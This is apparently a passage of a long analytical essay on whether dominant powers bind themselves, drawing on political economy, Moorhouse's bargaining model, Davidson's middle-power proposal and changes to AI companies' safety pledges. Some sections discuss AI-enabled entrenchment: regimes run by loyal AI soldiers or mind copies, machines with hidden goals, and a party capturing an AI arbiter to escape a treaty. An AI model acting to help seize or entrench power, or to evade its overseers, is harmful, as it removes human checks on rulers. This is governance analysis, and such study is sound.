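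The ruler can instead appoint a vice president and let that person build up a following. Suppose this guarantees the politicians at least a 0.2 chance of winning next year. Their average chance rises to 0.5, and next year becomes worth 0.45 to them. This brings the total to 1.45, just enough to prevent a rebellion, so the weak ruler stays in power by accepting a weaker position next year. A strong ruler, who takes office when the politicians' chance is only 0.3, faces a rebellion worth 0.54 to them. This ruler can prevent it by paying them 0.18 now, on top of the 0.36 they expect next year, and so does not need a powerful vice president. A dominant power is like a ruler whose opponents have almost no chance of winning in any year.

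Meng tests the idea on 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, from independence or majority rule to 2010. She records whether the constitution specified succession procedures and term limits, and whether the ruler filled posts such as vice president, prime minister and defence minister and kept the same people in them. She judges strength by how a leader came to power. According to Wescott's (2021) review of the book, strong leaders include founding fathers who led popular independence movements, coup leaders and leaders with oil money. Many weak leaders were successors who could not match their predecessors' reputations. She finds that leaders who began strong accepted fewer constraints.

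Meng's doctoral thesis, *The Organizational Weapon* (2016), estimated the size of the difference from an earlier set of 65 pairings of a leader with a ruling party, in 37 countries between 1960 and 2005. The table compares leaders of mass independence movements with other leaders whose parties existed before independence. The differences are in percentage points of the leader's time in office, adjusted for national income, oil, population, ethnic divisions and years in power.

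| Constraint | Difference for leaders of independence movements | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| A vice president or prime minister was in place | 30 points less | Yes |
| The same person held that post as in the year before | 35 points less | Yes |
| The constitution had a succession procedure | 24 points less | No |
| The constitution named who would succeed | 16 points less | No |
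| Someone other than the president held the defence ministry | 17 points more | No |

The first two differences are large, but with so few leaders the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 53 points. The result also depends heavily on the comparison group, since leaders of independence movements had a deputy about as often as leaders whose parties were founded after independence. Soldiers who had seized power created many of those later parties, and the book also counts these soldiers as strong, so this may not contradict the theory. Former rebel commanders fit the theory less well. They should be among the strongest leaders, but they gave the defence ministry to somebody else much more often than other leaders did. Nyerere, a founding father, also accepted limits.

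These results give premise 1 limited support. Rulers who could expect to survive without sharing power usually shared less of it. But they were strong only compared with other politicians in their own countries, and any of them could fall to a coup. Meng counts 236 successful coups in the world's dictatorships between 1950 and 2014. Concluding that a ruler in no danger at all would accept no constraints means extending the trend well beyond any case in the data.

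The thesis also contains some evidence against Hobbes. Ruling parties that created the post of vice president or prime minister kept it in 32 cases, and abolished it or left it empty in only five. Of 16 parties that put succession rules in the constitution, four later removed them. Most presidents who could have repealed these rules left them alone, and Meng thinks they did so because repeal is dangerous. Her example is Porfirio Díaz of Mexico, who announced that he would retire and let others run for president, then changed his mind and rigged the election of 1910. Other members of the elite joined his opponent in a rebellion that became the Mexican Revolution and drove him from power. With an army of loyal machines, he might have survived the rebellion easily.

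### Soldiers who expect a reward

Premise 2 overlooks the people who make a power dominant. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson imagines an island whose ruler collects an income and must fight off challengers who arrive at random. The ruler needs captains to win these battles, but their pay comes after victory, when the ruler is safe and would rather keep the money.

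The income a captain demands depends on the ruler's odds of winning. Suppose a challenger comes every five years on average, future income loses value at 5 percent a year, and a captain considers the danger and effort of each battle equivalent to losing 10 in income. If the ruler has an even chance of winning, a captain needs an income of 5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. If the ruler wins three times in four, 3.33 is enough, because the captain is more likely to keep receiving it. A bigger army improves the odds, so the ruler can pay each captain less, provided each captain believes the ruler will keep paying the others.

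An absolute ruler has trouble persuading his captains that he will pay them. Myerson defines an absolute ruler as one who deals with each captain separately, so that a captain who goes unpaid can leave but the others never hear of it. This tempts the ruler to cheat a few captains after every victory. The captains know this, so they believe his promises only if the army is fairly small. Myerson proves that an absolute ruler would always be better off with a larger army than these promises can support.

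In Myerson's model, the remedy is a court where the captains meet regularly. If the ruler cheats one of them, the rest find out and nobody fights for the ruler again. A court that can bring down the ruler also makes the ruler stronger than one who answers to nobody, because it lets the ruler recruit enough support to defeat rivals who have no such court.

The court works only while the ruler expects further battles. Suppose no challengers remain and none will ever come. In Myerson's formulas, a ruler who pays nobody has an income worth *R*/*δ*, where *R* is the yearly revenue and *δ* is the rate at which future income loses value. Paying *n* captains what it took to make them fight would reduce that by *nc*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of a battle to a captain and *p* is the chance of victory. The ruler would get nothing for the money and so does not pay the captains, however large the revenue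 is.

This makes a bid for permanent dominance difficult in a way that ordinary conquest is not. Supporters who help a leader win a war can normally expect the leader to need them again, but the more decisive the victory promises to be, the less they can rely on that to secure their reward. A government or company on the verge of a decisive advantage may still depend on thousands of engineers, officers and officials. If they think ahead, they will ask for guarantees while they can still refuse to work, and those guarantees will have to come from something that outlasts the victory. So even if premise 2 is true of a power that is already dominant, such a power could have become bound to its own supporters before it achieved dominance.

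Officials can restrain a ruler in peacetime as well. Rulers, ancient and modern, have depended on administrators to carry out their policies, and Dragu and Polborn (2013) study how this dependence can lead governments to respect legal limits. An order has no effect if the officials who should carry it out think doing so is too risky for them.

### Lenders

Governments have also needed lenders. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989) argued that England's kings had trouble borrowing because they could default at will. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change policy, and many members of Parliament came from the same wealthy class as the lenders. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about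 3 percent in the 1730s. In North and Weingast's view, the Crown became richer and stronger by giving up the power to break its promises to lenders.

The timing of the fall in interest rates fits this story less well than the growth in borrowing does. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution. They rose with wars and political instability, and moved together with rates in the Netherlands, which had no such revolution. If lenders had seen the new constitution as a binding promise, they should have lowered their rates much sooner. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. The reforms may still have mattered, since the Crown borrowed far more than before, but lenders seem to have waited for a long record of repayment before fully trusting the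 reforms.

Hobbes's question also applies to why the Crown didn't simply take back Parliament's new rights. Meng cites the political scientist Gary Cox's answer that Parliament gained control over how the government spent its tax revenue. A king who ruled without Parliament would have had to give up that revenue.

The Crown needed the money chiefly to fight France, a rival of similar or greater strength, so it depended on lenders partly because it was not dominant. A power with no wars left to fight would have less reason to borrow and could more easily wait for its taxes to come in.

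### Whether AI removes the need for people

Most of Myerson's reasoning would not apply to a ruler with loyal AI soldiers. He notes that an absolute ruler who could replace any captain at no cost would have no incentive to pay any of them. Copying a trained AI system costs very little compared with recruiting and training an officer, and the copy has no family to support and no hope of gaining an estate. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish coups, which a regime's own supporters launch or allow, from rebellions, which could succeed even if those supporters resisted. If AI systems with the regime's goals did all the essential work, coups would no longer be a threat, and rebellions would fail if the regime was powerful enough compared with its population.

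Lenders and workers might lose their influence in a similar way. A government that owned the robots and data centres behind most of its economy could fund itself from what they produced. It would have less need to tax people who could move away or stop working, and little need to borrow. Machines could also carry out orders that human officials would once have quietly ignored.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives an extreme example, in which Stalin could copy his own mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. But the copies would not necessarily trust each other. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Each copy of Stalin would want to be in charge, so the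 copies might need binding promises more than most groups do. AI systems designed from the start to share one impersonal goal would avoid this conflict.

This argument depends on alignment. If the machines had goals of their own, their ruler would again need supporters who expected a reward, and would find it harder to tell what they were planning than with human supporters. Even if engineers solved alignment, somebody would have to decide whose orders the machines obeyed. A dominant power would probably be a government, a company or an alliance, and many people inside it could hope to control the machines. A president and the head of an AI company might together defeat every outsider and still have Myerson's problem with each other until one of them had sole control.

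### A monopolist who cannot keep the price up

A power with no rivals and no need of human soldiers could still lose by being unable to bind itself. The economist Ronald Coase showed how in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), using the example of a person who owned all the land in the United States and was therefore the only seller of something that never wears out.

Suppose a company is the only maker of a machine that lasts forever and costs nothing to produce. For every buyer who values the machine at 100, another values it at 40. Buyers each want one machine, are in no hurry, and are too small to affect the price on their own. If the company could commit to a permanent price of 100, it would sell one machine to each pair of buyers and earn 100. At a permanent price of 40, it would sell two and earn 80. So it would like to promise never to sell for less than 100.

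Once the keener buyers had paid 100, only those who value the machine at 40 would be left, and the company would gain by cutting the price to 40. The keener buyers can foresee this and lose almost nothing by waiting, so they wait. Nobody pays much more than 40, and the company therefore earns about 80 from each pair instead of 100, even though it has no competitor. Coase suggested several ways to avoid this loss, such as leasing the land rather than selling it, or promising to buy it back at the original price. A monopolist that leases has no reason to cut the price later, because that would reduce its own rents.

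The same thing can happen to a state that has no rivals. A dominant power might own the asteroids and want settlers to open mines on them. A mine costs a settler 50 and yields 100. The power announces a tax of 30, which would leave the settler a profit of 20. But once the mine exists, the power could take nearly the whole 100, and the settler couldn't stop it. Settlers who expect this stay at home, and the power collects nothing instead of 30. It would be richer if it could bind itself to the tax of 30.

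So a lack of rivals is not enough to make premise 2 true. Coase's buyers have influence because they can refuse to buy, and the settlers because they can refuse to dig. A dominant power with capable AI could send robots to dig the mines, or force people to go. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much the power wants that it can neither build nor take by force. If it wants only security and resources, there may be very little. But it might also want people to tell it the truth, or to move somewhere, invest and raise children there because they trust the arrangements to last. Those choices depend on what people expect the power to do later. Even here, a ruthless ruler might find a substitute. Forethought thinks the subjects of a post-AGI dictatorship would probably endorse the regime, because it would have designed most of them to do so.

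### Binding one's successors

Premise 1 has exceptions, because some leaders would restrict the future even if nobody's cooperation depended on it. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually came back, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that Akhenaten might have prevented this if he had had the means. His successors were not yet in a position to help or harm him, so a binding religious law would have won him nothing from them, but he would have wanted one because he cared what they did.

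Rulers with strong convictions have good reason to worry that their heirs won't share them. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Small changes at each handover also add up. If each generation kept 95 percent of what the previous one had retained of a founder's values, only 36 percent would remain after twenty generations. An AI system that captured 90 percent of those values and never had to hand over power would do far better, despite being a worse match at the start. Finnveden and colleagues, who don't use these numbers, say that a group might prefer an AGI that mostly shares its values to a long line of human heirs.

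A leader may also distrust what its own government will become. The clearest case is weapons that could destroy civilisation if used even once. If a government has one chance in a thousand each year of falling into the hands of someone who would use them, the chance of this happening within a thousand years is 63 percent. A dominant power that took this risk seriously might put the weapons permanently beyond anyone's reach, including its own. It might also be able to accept the loss of flexibility. Finnveden and colleagues expect a society with advanced AI to be extremely rich, and people who already have nearly everything they can use may be willing to spend a good deal to keep the future close to their ideals.

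The main doubt is whether many leaders would bind themselves in this way. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build a very stable institution that they could not alter if they later changed their minds. People usually trust their own future judgement more than their heirs'. Longer lives would make the choice rarer, because a ruler who never aged would have no heirs to worry about. However, Forethought describes people who might want to restrict even themselves, such as a religious zealot who uses future technology to make their own faith immune to evidence. Others might alter themselves in this way to prove their loyalty to a party, but they would do so to win other people's trust, as we would expect from premise 1.

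Rulers who want to bind their successors are easy to confuse with rulers who want to stay in power, since both build loyal armies and suppress opposition. The difference is whether their machines would ever disobey them. Machine copies of Stalin would protect his rule, and he could still change any policy he liked. A founder who cared more about a constitution than about ruling would want an enforcer that upheld it against everyone, including the founder. To guarantee that, the founder would have to destroy the override code that a ruler seeking to stay in power would keep.

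A leader who built stable institutions purely for self-protection could later decide to use them to make the current rules permanent, perhaps in old age or after quarrelling with an heir. AGI could bring so many inventions and upheavals within a few years that human leaders would need unusually stable institutions just to stay in office for a normal lifetime. Finnveden and colleagues note that much of the effort such institutions require, such as constant checks on the AI systems that run the state, might come at the start, so making them last ten or a hundred times longer might take little more.

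A dominant democracy with no equal abroad could still have an ordinary political motive to bind itself, because the parties competing to run it may be near-equal rivals. A governing party that expected to lose the next election might want an AI enforcer to hold the winners to the existing rules, and might accept the same limits on itself in return.

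## Deals to share power or benefits made before anyone is dominant

A power that has already won may see no reason to share anything. Before then, neither side knows whether it will win, so each could gain from an agreement that the winner will share. Insurance works the same way, since a homeowner can buy cover against lightning only before it strikes. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse argues that rival powers could insure each other against losing an AI race, but only if they do so early.

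### Moorhouse's model

Moorhouse supposes that the United States and China both want a decisive strategic advantage, and that without a deal exactly one of them will get it. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they own, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each country therefore values *r* units at log₁₀ *r*, which makes winning worth 4 and losing worth 0.

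Let *p* be the chance that the United States wins. Racing is then worth 4*p* to the United States and 4(1 − *p*) to China. For the United States, a guaranteed amount *r* is as good as racing when log₁₀ *r* = 4*p*, so *r* = 10^(4*p*). For China, the amount is 10^(4(1 − *p*)). At even odds, both amounts are 100 units. Each country would then prefer a guaranteed 101 units to a coin toss between 10,000 units and 1, and an even split would give each of them 5,000.

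The surplus is whatever remains of the 10,000 units once each country has received the least it would accept:

*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, both countries would do better with almost any division than by racing, even if one of them got 98 percent. An even split remains acceptable until one country would demand more than half the total, or 5,000 units. The United States reaches that point when 4*p* equals log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.7, which is a 92.5 percent chance of winning. By symmetry, both countries accept an even split when the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. At 99 percent a deal is still possible, but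 the United States would insist on at least 91 percent of the total.

### Who gains from waiting

The expected surplus also shrinks over time, whatever the odds are today. Moorhouse assumes that the two countries share one estimate of *p* and revise it rationally. If they expected next year's estimate to be higher, they would raise today's to match, so today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold next year. The graph of the surplus against *p* is an arch, so a move away from even odds lowers the surplus by more than an equal move toward even odds would raise it.

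Suppose the American chance is 90 percent today and is equally likely to be 85 or 95 percent in a year. The surplus today is 6,016 units. In a year it would be 7,484 at 85 percent or 3,688 at 95 percent, an average of 5,586.

In the model, the leading country, the United States, prefers to wait, while China prefers to sign now. Suppose the two countries would divide the surplus equally whenever they signed. Signing today would give the United States 6,989 units. Waiting would give it either 6,254 or 8,154, and it values that gamble as much as a guaranteed 7,141. China would get 3,011 by signing today. Waiting would give it either 3,746 or 1,846, which it values as much as a guaranteed 2,630.

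China can still persuade the United States to sign early by offering better terms. If it offered 7,200 units today and kept 2,800, both countries would do better than if they waited. Moorhouse argues that the side that is behind can always offer such terms and still gain, because delay wastes value that the two could otherwise share.

China can't pay up front the 211 units it has added to its offer, because Moorhouse imagines each country owning about 10 units before the race is decided. It can only promise the United States a larger share later. If China then won against the odds, it would have to hand 7,200 units to a country that could no longer threaten it. A side payment therefore needs the same enforcement as the deal it is meant to secure.

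### Testing the model

The result depends heavily on how much the two countries fear losing. If each valued every unit equally, the United States would demand about 5,000 units at even odds and about 9,000 with a 90 percent chance of winning. The two countries' demands would add up to 10,001 units at any odds, one more than exist, so there would be no surplus and no deal. A square-root function falls between this case and the earlier result. It gives a surplus of 4,900 units at even odds, and both countries accept an even split only while the American chance of winning is between about 30 and 70 percent.

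It is hard to know which utility function describes a real government. One that mainly wants its people to be safe and comfortable might be close to logarithmic, because a small share of the resources in space would be more than enough for that. A government that wanted as much of the universe as possible to live by its ideology would come closer to valuing each unit of resources equally, and so might be willing to gamble everything on winning.

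The model leaves out the damage done by war, which in Fearon's account is the reason to settle. If the race led to a war that destroyed 1,000 of the 10,000 units, even countries that valued every unit equally would together gain about 1,000 units by agreeing.

Overconfidence makes a deal harder to reach. If each government thought its own chance of winning was 80 percent, they would demand 3,170 units between them and could easily agree. If each thought its chance was 95 percent, they would demand 12,619 units between them, which is more than there is to divide, and might both refuse a deal that would have been good for both.

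The most serious problem arises after the race is over, when the winner would have to give up 5,000 of its 10,000 units to keep to an even split. A deal between near-equal rivals therefore has to either prevent both from becoming dominant or restrain the one that does. The enforcement methods that Moorhouse considers, such as balanced growth and AI systems bound to the treaty, are meant to do one or the other.

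Because the winner's utility is logarithmic, a fairly small risk of losing almost everything could be enough to make it keep the deal. It values 10,000 units at 4 and 5,000 units at 3.7, so it would rather keep the deal if breaking it carried an 8 percent chance of leaving it with a single unit. A few hidden missile submarines might create a risk of that size. But a power with a decisive advantage would otherwise face almost no such risk, so the threat would have to come from something the two countries built before either of them won.

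### Sharing control and sharing gains

Giving each country half of the future could mean a power-sharing deal, in which each governs its own half with its own laws and armed forces, or a benefit-sharing pledge, in which one country governs everything and sends half of the income to the other. The two might be worth the same amount of money in the first year. But a country that receives income from an all-powerful neighbour cannot force it to keep paying, whereas a country that controls its own half may be able to defend it.

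Moorhouse also prefers shared control for moral reasons. A single autocrat could impose one narrow set of values on everyone, and nobody could leave. With even two separate systems, people could compare them, and groups with different moral views could trade, each conceding what it cared about less. Someone unsure which values are right has reason to prefer this to a world governed by a single view.

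Rivals could also share control instead of dividing it. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the forum post that introduced Moorhouse's essay, suggests that the United States and China jointly build one "consensus" superintelligence and give it the aim of doing good. The commenter thinks this would be almost as feasible as splitting resources, since the two countries might have to build something similar anyway to enforce a split. Another commenter objects that if they could cooperate that much, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely.

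The best-known benefit-sharing pledge is meant for companies. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose that AI developers sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinary profits, meaning profits equal to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Suppose a clause took half of a company's profits above 1 percent of world output. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, a company that made $3 trillion in profit would owe $1 trillion, and one that made $100 billion would owe nothing.

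Signing such a promise costs a company little, because the company will probably never make enough money to owe anything, and signing may win it goodwill from governments, employees and the public. The promise relies on the same uncertainty as Moorhouse's deal. A contract is also harder to escape than a statement of principles, because the company can't cancel it alone and a court can order payment. But the clause would take effect only once the company was enormously wealthy, and by then it might be able to move its profits into a business that had never signed, get the law changed, or ignore the court. The recipients would also get only money, with no say in what the company's AI systems do.

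### Bargaining while the leader still needs help

Most countries have no realistic chance of winning the race, so they can't offer either leader the insurance that Moorhouse describes. They may still be able to affect who wins. Tom Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, proposes that Britain, the European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan use that influence while they have it. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence first, and thinks the United States might then produce about 99 percent of the world's output. But the United States can't be sure of beating China, and it needs chips and chipmaking machines from its allies.

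Davidson doesn't estimate the value of such help, but Moorhouse's logarithm suggests it could be large. If the allies' support raised the American chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, the United States would be better off with it even after giving them three quarters of its winnings. The difficulty for the allies is that they provide the chips now but would receive their share only after the victory.

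The first stage of Davidson's plan is for the middle powers to stay strong for as long as they can. Above all, they would insist on access to the best AI systems on the same commercial terms as American companies get, and on comparable access for their armed forces. They could get this in several ways:

- by hosting secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access
- by using so much frontier AI that the companies would lose a lot of money by cutting them off
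- by buying large stakes in the companies
- by supporting American foreign policy
- by building enough of a relationship with China that they could credibly sell it their chips instead

Davidson thinks access to American AI might be enough to keep the allies rich. AI creates most of its economic value in combination with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies also undercut each other on price, much of the gain would go to their customers. But the United States could easily withdraw access, so Davidson suggests that the allies later demand kill switches on American data centres, which would let them destroy the data centres if they were cut off. This would discourage the United States from breaking the agreement, at least while it still depended on those sites.

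In the second stage, the middle powers would demand that any American superintelligence refuse to help conquer them. The United States might agree, since it could still become as rich as it liked, and in return other countries would trade with it and leave its data centres alone. But Davidson recognises that for the commitment to be truly binding, the United States would have to be unable to attack even if it retrained the AI, switched it off, built a better one, changed the law or used its armed forces to destroy the data centres running it. It would have to give up military and political power to AI permanently, which Americans might reasonably consider insane. Inspectors would also have to judge who would win a fight between the AI and its makers, which is much harder than checking whether a training run followed the rules.

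Davidson therefore expects a gradual handover, with no clear moment at which people lose the ability to take back control. One commenter doubts that the timing can work, because the handover would have to come early enough to reassure the middle powers but late enough that trusting the AI was not reckless. The same commenter worries that encouraging the middle powers to play the United States and China off against each other in the first stage might lead to chaos. Davidson concedes that a world with more strong powers could be more prone to war and to dangerous races. The plan's main advantage is that the United States would be asked for commitments while it still had something to lose by refusing. Each year of delay weakens the allies' position, as it does China's in Moorhouse's model.

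### A coalition with fixed votes and an end date

The allies could instead ask for a share in the project itself. Forethought's January 2026 note on AGI and world government considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI came to rule the world. Someone has to decide what the AGI's constitution says and who may change it, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then gained a decisive advantage, that board would in effect be a world government. The note offers its recommendations tentatively, and its reasons for them apply if this scenario is plausible.

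The note favours a project run by a coalition of democratic governments. A private company would probably answer to its chief executive or its largest shareholders, and neither has been tested as a ruler. If several governments shared control and one became authoritarian, the others could resist. The proposed coalition leaves out some countries, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up as much power as including every country would require. The note also argues that moving from one ruler to representatives of hundreds of millions of people would increase the diversity of values far more than extending representation from there to all eight billion.

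Under the note's proposal, each member would have a fixed number of votes, weighted to reflect its size. The number has to be fixed because AGI could make it possible to create people quickly. If each person had a vote, a country could take over by running a billion digital citizens on its computers, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. The votes have to be weighted because, with one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. The drawback is that a country would gain no votes even if it later grew tenfold for good reasons.

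The arrangement would be temporary. Members would sign a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The note argues that people will design a much better world government once they have thought about it for longer and have AGI to help them. Expiry would also return the release to the members, but only if the AGI obeyed the agreement and no member had gained enough control of the AGI to refuse.

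Under the note's proposal, countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty. Without these, a country that expects a foreign project to rule it may steal the model weights, skip safety work to catch up, or bomb the data centres. The promises to outsiders would be much harder to make credible than the members' power-sharing deal, because outsiders would have no votes with which to defend them.

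### What AI companies did with their own pledges

Several AI companies made unilateral promises, before any of them was dominant, to share their gains or hold back in certain circumstances. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, so that most of the value OpenAI created would benefit everyone. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds.

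The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had been extremely successful. Suppose investors put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and the company eventually had $10 trillion to distribute. The investors would get at most $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would get the other $9 trillion. With ordinary shares, a nonprofit that owned a quarter of the company would get $2.5 trillion. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, it would double about every four years. The post adds that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

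In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services widely available. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also said easier access to capital would help the company with mergers and acquisitions.

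OpenAI kept another part of its original structure, the nonprofit's control of the company. A month earlier, an open letter whose signers included three Nobel laureates had urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block a plan that would have ended that control. OpenAI said it decided to keep the nonprofit in control after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The attorneys general had legal power over the nonprofit, so OpenAI was not the only party with a say, but they didn't prevent the end of the cap.

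In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was worried about a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no one outside the company to judge whether a rival met the description.

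*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out a new list of OpenAI's guiding principles which, as Euronews' *openai just changed its principals heres whats changing* (2026) reported, has no promise to step aside for another project. Altman doesn't explain the omission. The closest he comes to a reason is a section on adaptability, where he says that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns more, and that it will be open about when, how and why its principles change. He does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is a forecast, and he names no condition that would trigger it.

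Anthropic's pledge was more detailed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out safeguards that the company would need once its models reached certain levels of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

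In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the risk to society depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, those others would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An executive gave TIME the same reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

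Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement. The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without them. A RAND report had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

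The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match one of its highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay as needed to match them. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

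Under the 2023 pledge, Anthropic was like the country in the earlier payoff table that complies whatever its rival does and loses most when the rival cheats. The new pledge is closer to a conditional commitment, but Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold, and the first condition is hard to meet while three American companies share the lead. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

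In the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics of the change argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it wants. One said Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding the company to the mast, and another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on it. He had earlier suggested that voluntary pledges include an escape clause in case a less careful rival got close to building more capable models. Such a clause might have allowed the 2023 pledge to survive, but it would also have made the pledge weaker.

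These companies' changes to their promises show how rivalry affects a promise that only one side makes. OpenAI cited the number of strong competitors when it dropped the cap, and Anthropic cited the danger of pausing alone. None of the companies was dominant at the time, so the changes aren't evidence of how a dominant company would behave. Near-equal rivals have more reason than a dominant power to make mutual deals, but they may find it harder to keep promises that their competitors haven't made.

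### The danger of signing too early

Deals that are possible only because the parties lack information may be bad deals for the same reason. Moorhouse distinguishes regret over how a deal turned out from regret over a mistake. Somebody who insures a house that never burns down has lost the premium but made no mistake. By contrast, many Russians misjudged what they owned in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became immensely rich.

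Moorhouse worries that people could make the same mistake with the resources that AI opens up, and that it might be permanent. Someone whose work no longer earns much can't win back a fortune by working. Governments could make similar errors if their leaders rely on AI advice they don't fully understand, or sign deals based on moral views that later generations reject. A treaty can specify who gets what in each outcome its drafters can imagine, but AI may produce outcomes that none of them thought of.

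As a safeguard, Moorhouse suggests capping private deals so that nobody could stake more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. A similar limit might suit great powers even better. If the winner in Moorhouse's model had to give the loser only 10 percent, the winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would get 1,000. With even odds of winning, each country would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 if they raced and 5,000 if they split everything equally. So a transfer much smaller than half would provide most of the insurance. It would also be easier to enforce, because the winner would give up a tenth of its resources instead of half, so a chance of ruin just over 1 percent would be enough to stop it from cheating.

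An expiry date limits how long a mistake in a deal can last. The United States and China could divide only the resources they expected to use within twenty years, then renegotiate near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent would turn out to be, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But if one country is much stronger by the time they renegotiate, it can demand better terms, and the weaker one loses most of the insurance the deal gave it. Both countries know this in advance, so they may spend the twenty years racing for the stronger position, and the original deal could collapse before it expires.

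Moorhouse also suggests tests to ensure that people understand what they are signing, and limits on what they can do with the resources they gain, such as a ban on using them to build weapons. A strict test would exclude many people, and people would disagree about how strict it should be, as they already do about consent to euthanasia and organ donation.

The remaining safeguard is a way to void deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. Courts release people from contracts signed under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, but not just because someone used poor judgement. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds, and suggests that the parties could name a future AI model to decide whether their deal had been badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from the regret of whoever lost out. In a deal between great powers, the winner would have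 a strong incentive to claim that it had made a mistake. If it could gain control of the AI model judging that claim, it could get out of the treaty without breaking it.

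## Promises of restraint from a power expected to become dominant

A country that expects to win an AI race may refuse to share its winnings but still be willing to promise not to conquer anyone. It would be giving up much less than half the future, and a frightened rival might settle for that promise. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

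### How large a shift in power leads to war

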